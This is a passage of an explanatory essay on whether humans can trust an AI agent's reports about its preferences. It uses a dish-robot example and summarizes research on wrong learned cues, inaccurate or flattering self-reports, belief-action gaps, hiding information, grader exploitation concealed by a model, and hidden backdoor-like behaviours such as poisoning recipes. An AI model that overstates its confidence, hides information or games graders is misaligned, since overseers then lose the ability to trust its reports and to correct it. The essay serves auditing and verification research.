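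Suppose the dish robot's user has weights A, and the robot keeps asking them to consider only height. The robot's estimate of the height weight might grow from −0.6 to −0.9, which leaves at most −0.44 for stacking. At a clear counter, the robot would still carry the plates low and stack them. With a vase in the way, it would carry them low and leave them off the stack (−0.44 against −0.9), although this user would rather have them high and stacked.

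Some participants noticed the same limitation. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without being told where to look. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns their preference for each feature, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instruction would confuse people. The dish robot could begin by asking its user to compare paths only by height. Once it had learned that they wanted the plates kept low, it could show them two paths, a high one that stacks the plates and a low one that doesn't, and ask which fault bothers them less.

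## Can the human rely on what the agent conveys?

Suppose the dish robot tells its user that it is 99% sure they want the plates stacked. This could mislead the user in three ways, each of which needs a different check. If the stack has always stood on a blue mat, the robot may have learned to put plates on the mat rather than to stack them. If a language model writes the robot's report, the report may not describe what causes the robot's behaviour. And if the robot is rewarded when its user stops teaching, it has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

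### Learning the wrong cue

If the user hates clattering plates but the dish robot has no feature for noise, more answers about height and stacking will only make the robot more confident. No report of its uncertainty can alert the user to the missing feature, because the robot measures uncertainty across candidate preferences that all leave out noise.

A neural network can respond to anything in its input, including things that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games. The networks learned some strange rules even though they were trained on the true rewards, which should be easier to learn from than human answers.

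In one game, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. The network learned to give 1 point whenever no goal block was visible. Michaud and colleagues first suspected this from a saliency map of the network's inputs, then tested it with edited images. When they deleted the block, the network gave about 1 point, although the agent had not reached it. When they added a second block, the network gave about 0, although the agent had just reached the first.

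Watching the agent play would not have exposed the fault. Agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version of the game with two goals. But if the game contained an object that destroyed every goal block, the learned reward would send the agent straight to it.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display. Its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display, but an agent trained on those predictions still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Saliency maps can therefore raise false alarms, because they show what a learned reward depends on but not how much that dependence will affect the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a map revealing no problem could give engineers a false sense of security.

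More data of the same kind may not help. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose training data include people walking dogs but never a dog alone. The data fit both a rule of stopping for people with dogs and a rule of stopping for people or dogs. In their experiments, agents learned from ranked trajectories and then ranked trajectories in new situations. The agents' accuracy stopped improving after 128 training trajectories with a linear reward and 1,024 with a neural network. Similarly, the dish robot could ask a hundred questions about a stack on a blue mat without finding out whether the mat matters.

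### Asking a language model to state its preferences

The dish robot uses the same list of numbers, its belief, to plan its path and to compute its report, though the report may leave things out. A language model has no such list to read out. It produces both its choices and its descriptions of them as text, and training it to choose differently does not necessarily change how it describes itself.

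*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two match. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height. They gave each character five random preference weights between −100 and 100, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

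The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

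| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could therefore describe preferences they had learned only from examples. Training on reports also improved their descriptions of weights nobody had deliberately taught them, raising the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80.

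Their method builds on *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. Plunkett and colleagues report that those models could describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although the training examples never named them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to produce this ability, and that the internal representations behind it were specific to each domain.

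Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have taught the models to describe themselves correctly without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the experiment has strong controls, but that the models may be repeating stored knowledge about themselves. A user mainly needs the report to be accurate, but its source matters if the model changes, because a stored description may go out of date.

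### Where self-reports fail

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, with a correlation of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report the learned preferences accurately. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their learned preferences, and the researchers could not explain why.

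Accurate reports also came later in training than accurate choices. Partway through training, one 32-billion-parameter model chose well (0.82) but described its choices poorly (0.25). After three times as many training steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Testing only the choices at the earlier point would not have revealed that the reports were unreliable.

A model may also be able to say what it would do without being able to state the rule behind it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would avoid, the average number of the five it named fell from 0.48 before training to 0.16 with one training method and 0.07 with another.

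When the model was asked instead which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, it correctly predicted whether it would leave out each banned ingredient 87.8% of the time. Someone who knew only how often it avoided each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. So a user who gets a poor answer to "What are your rules?" could try asking "What would you do with this load?"

Even questions about behaviour can get poor answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, including how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked the models to predict their own behaviour and compared these predictions with ones that used no self-knowledge.

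| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The models seem to know how AI assistants tend to behave but to know little about how they differ from one another. Larger models were not detectably better. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general.

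These results are much worse than those of Plunkett and colleagues, but the two studies asked models about different things. Plunkett and colleagues asked about the weights in one type of choice, which the models had practised many times. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often the models would do something across many situations, and suggest that no single computation inside a model represents such a rate. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions narrowly but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

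If a language model ran the dish robot, its user could adapt the comparison with AI agents in general by asking how high the robot will carry the plates, and then how high a typical dish robot would carry them. If the two answers are the same, the first is weak evidence about this particular robot.

### Acting against a stated belief

An accurate report of an agent's beliefs is a poor guide to its behaviour if the agent doesn't act on them. After its first answer, the dish robot's best plan, to carry the plates low and stack them, has an expected regret of 0.30. If the robot left the plates off the stack, its expected regret would be 1.09. The extra 0.79 is a *belief-action gap*, the reward the robot expects to lose by ignoring its belief.

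In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, as it moved through a maze to find a key and open a door. They estimated the model's belief about the state of the maze from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing.

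The first figure is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the immediate moves, and random guessing among four directions would get 25% right. They predicted 45% of the moves made after reasoning. The researchers also give three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text announced a decision, the choice had almost always stopped changing already, typically about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) earlier. Someone reading along could therefore think the model was still undecided after its choice was fixed.

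*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote with what they did. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, it writes down which answers are still possible. On turns where the agent did not have enough evidence and had itself listed several possible answers, untrained models gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task, even though they had been instructed to wait.

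The researchers then trained the agents in a simulator that used Bayes' rule to work out which answers the evidence still allowed. It rewarded them for gathering evidence while several answers were possible, and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. Training cut premature answers to between 0.1% and 2.2% of the turns when several answers were still possible. What the agents wrote also predicted their next actions better, but it did not become consistently more accurate, and when they named a single answer, it was often wrong.

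Both experiments concern beliefs about a maze or a hidden object, not about a person's preferences, but the same fault would be easy to recognise in a dish robot. It might truthfully say, "I don't know whether you want the plates carried low or high", and then carry a load high without asking. A user should therefore ask the robot both to report its uncertainty and to state a rule for acting on it, such as "If I'm unsure about something that matters to you, I'll ask before I start."

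### When misleading the human pays

The shared reward in a CIRL game removes the robot's reason to mislead the human, but only if that reward really is the human's.

Suppose the dish robot's designer also gives it 1 point whenever the user approves it for work without further questions. If the robot admits that it is unsure about height, the user teaches it about height, which cuts the expected regret to 0.04 and gives the robot an expected score of −0.04. If it claims to have learned everything, the user approves it at once, and it gets 1 point with an expected regret of 0.30, for an expected score of 0.70. The designer may have meant the point to reward fast learning, but the robot scores higher by overstating what it knows.

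The robot also needs an accurate model of how the human will react. Suppose it shares its user's reward exactly but expects them to panic on hearing of a 0.9% chance that they want the plates kept apart. It would leave that possibility out of its report to spare them the worry. If the user would actually have calmly replied "No, always stack them", the robot has missed an easy correction.

Even a helpful assistant that models the human correctly may have reason to hide information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study a version of the CIRL game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. They prove that the assistant's best strategy sometimes includes interfering with what the human observes.

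An agent may hide information from a human to find out what they want. Suppose a dishwashing robot doesn't know whether its user prefers soft or rough sponges, and the soft one is worn out. A user who can see the wear will take the rough sponge whatever their taste. If the robot hides the wear, the user's choice shows which kind they like. The user may get a worn sponge today, but the robot can buy the right kind from then on. Emmons and colleagues show that this reason for hiding information disappears if the human can tell the agent their preferences. They also find that a human who chooses noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, can give the agent another reason to interfere with what the human sees.

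A shared reward therefore doesn't guarantee openness. A designer who wants the robot never to hide anything from its user has to require that separately, and should give the user an easy way to state a preference.

### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* compares its test of a finished robot to a driving test. A robot passes if everything it might choose to do is best for the human, even if its weights don't exactly match the human's.

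To build the test, the human's side lists each situation, the best option in it and every worse option. For each pair, the robot's weights must satisfy

θ_robot · (f(best) − f(worse)) > 0

In tasks with many steps, f stands for the features the robot can expect to accumulate after taking an action. *Value Alignment Verification* proves that a robot that meets every condition will choose only actions that are best for the human in that environment. The human's side computes the conditions once and can then apply them to any robot.

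Suppose the dish robot's user has weights A. In the kitchen with a clear counter, the best path is (0,0), low and stacked. Preferring it to (1,0) requires a negative weight on height, and preferring it to (0,1) requires a negative weight on stacking distance. Any robot that meets both conditions also prefers (0,0) to (1,1), so the test doesn't need that comparison. It needs only two questions for this kitchen and a third for the kitchen with the vase.

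| Robot's weights | Low or high, both stacked | Stacked or not, both low | Vase: high and stacked, or low and off the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−0.6, −0.8) | Right | Right | Right |
| B (0.6, −0.8) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C (−0.6, 0.8) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D (−0.8, −0.6) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| (0, −1) | Tie | Right | Right |

The robot with weights (0, −1) gives height no weight. It might happen to carry the plates low whenever anyone is watching, so the test counts a tie as a failure. Watching a robot's actions can't rule out that coincidence, and the paper states that action queries alone can't verify exact alignment. To verify that, the human has to ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, the values it assigns to actions, or its preferences between trajectories.

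The robot with weights D fails only the vase question, so the test has to include the situations that expose misalignment. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a human who can design the test environments needs only two of them to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

The guarantee assumes that the robot and the human use the same features, that the reward is linear in those features, and that the robot acts on the reward it is asked about. If the features don't distinguish the stack from the mat, the robot can pass the test without learning the difference. A language model might pass by giving good answers and then act on something else, and an agent that gains from approval could say whatever the tester wants to hear.

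An ordinary user acting as the tester can't write down their own weights, so the paper suggests learning their reward from preference questions and generating the test from that. But if the test relies on the same features and the same kind of answers as the robot's training, it may have the same blind spots. It would be safer to write some test questions by hand, using situations the robot has never asked about.

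### Checking the reasons as well as the answers

The method in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* can find some wrong cues before the robot meets a situation where they matter. A tester asks the robot to explain the reward in a situation from its training data, rather than asking which path it prefers. The robot gives the reward and shows how much each feature contributed to it.

Suppose the car that has never encountered a dog without a person stops, as it should, when a person crosses with a dog. If its explanation of the reward for stopping gives the dog hardly any weight, the tester can infer that the car might not stop for a dog by itself. Similarly, the dish robot's explanation of last night's load might give weight to the mat but none to the stack.

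If the tester rejects the explanation, the method corrects the reward:

1. The agent draws another plausible reward from its belief and explains that one too.
2. The tester chooses the better of the two explanations.
3. The agent rules out rewards whose explanations are closer to the rejected one, and updates its belief.
4. The tester checks the new most likely reward, and the process repeats until it passes.

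Mahmud and colleagues calculate that, for a linear reward, each choice between two random explanations halves the range of possible rewards on average. At that rate, four choices would rule out over 90% of the range. In practice, the agents needed about 64 choices to reach their highest accuracy with linear rewards and 256 with neural networks, which is a lot to ask of a person.

The method did work in simulated tasks where two features had always appeared together during training. In one, an agent had to collect coins and avoid enemies whose colours had changed since training. Agents that learned only from ranked trajectories averaged 0. Agents that also learned from choices between explanations averaged 29.1, and the best possible result was 29.3.

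The type of explanation mattered. Saliency maps show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. In the dog task, they showed that dogs were important but not whether the car should stop for them. Similarly, a dish robot that reported only how much weight it gives to height would leave its user unsure whether it prefers more height or less.

The method assumes the tester's choices are accurate, so the tester must know the right reason as well as the right behaviour. The explanation also has to include the feature in question, because testers won't notice that a feature such as noise is missing from a list unless they think of it themselves. Software computes each explanation directly from the reward function, which protects against reports that don't match the reward and gives the agent no chance to choose flattering words. Both protections disappear if a language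 model writes the explanation.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

A user can also judge what the agent would do in situations it hasn't met. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) presents ReQueST, a method that collects these judgments before the agent acts in the real world. ReQueST learns a model of how the environment works, uses it to generate imaginary behaviour for a person to label as good or bad, and then trains a reward model on those labels.

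ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour: behaviour the learned reward rates very highly, behaviour it rates very poorly, behaviour on which several learned rewards disagree, and behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled. Searching for disagreement is like asking an informative question, but searching for high ratings is better at exposing a reward that has learned the wrong cue. A dish robot that had learned to value the mat might generate a video of itself placing plates on a mat in an empty room. Its reward models might all rate this very highly, so a search for disagreement would miss it. The user would see the mistake at once from the video, without any real plates being at risk.

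Michaud and colleagues' edited images served a similar purpose, but the researchers had to guess the fault before designing them. ReQueST searches automatically, but it can only generate situations its model of the environment can represent. If the model was trained in a kitchen where the mat never moved, it may never produce a mat without a stack.

Hypothetical behaviour shows what the learned reward favours, regardless of what the agent says about itself, but not whether the deployed agent will act on that reward. To check whether it does, someone still has to compare a sample of the agent's real behaviour with what it said it would do.

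### Looking inside an agent that won't admit something

Developers who can examine a model's internal workings can also check how much it relies on the same components when it makes a choice and when it describes that choice. Atkinson and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. It averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported their preferences accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the reports. But the two groups overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about whether any one model reports accurately.

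If a model has learned to hide something, a developer can try to train it to be more open. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of models known behaviours and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that makes such models describe what they have learned. When they attached it to 56 other models that had been trained to deny their concerning behaviours, 50 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

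The adapter was less successful at revealing the preference behind a set of behaviours. One model had learned to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to conceal this. It admitted to 2 of 52 such behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated their common aim, which was to get high scores from the grader.

Adapters can also report behaviours that a model never learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the same approach on models with seven other hidden behaviours, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. For some of the behaviours, the adapter almost never produced a correct report, and more than 95% of its reports described something the model had not learned. Training a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own training data, detected all seven behaviours and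 produced about half as many false reports. An auditor still has to test each report, for example by asking the model for a fish recipe and checking the ingredients.
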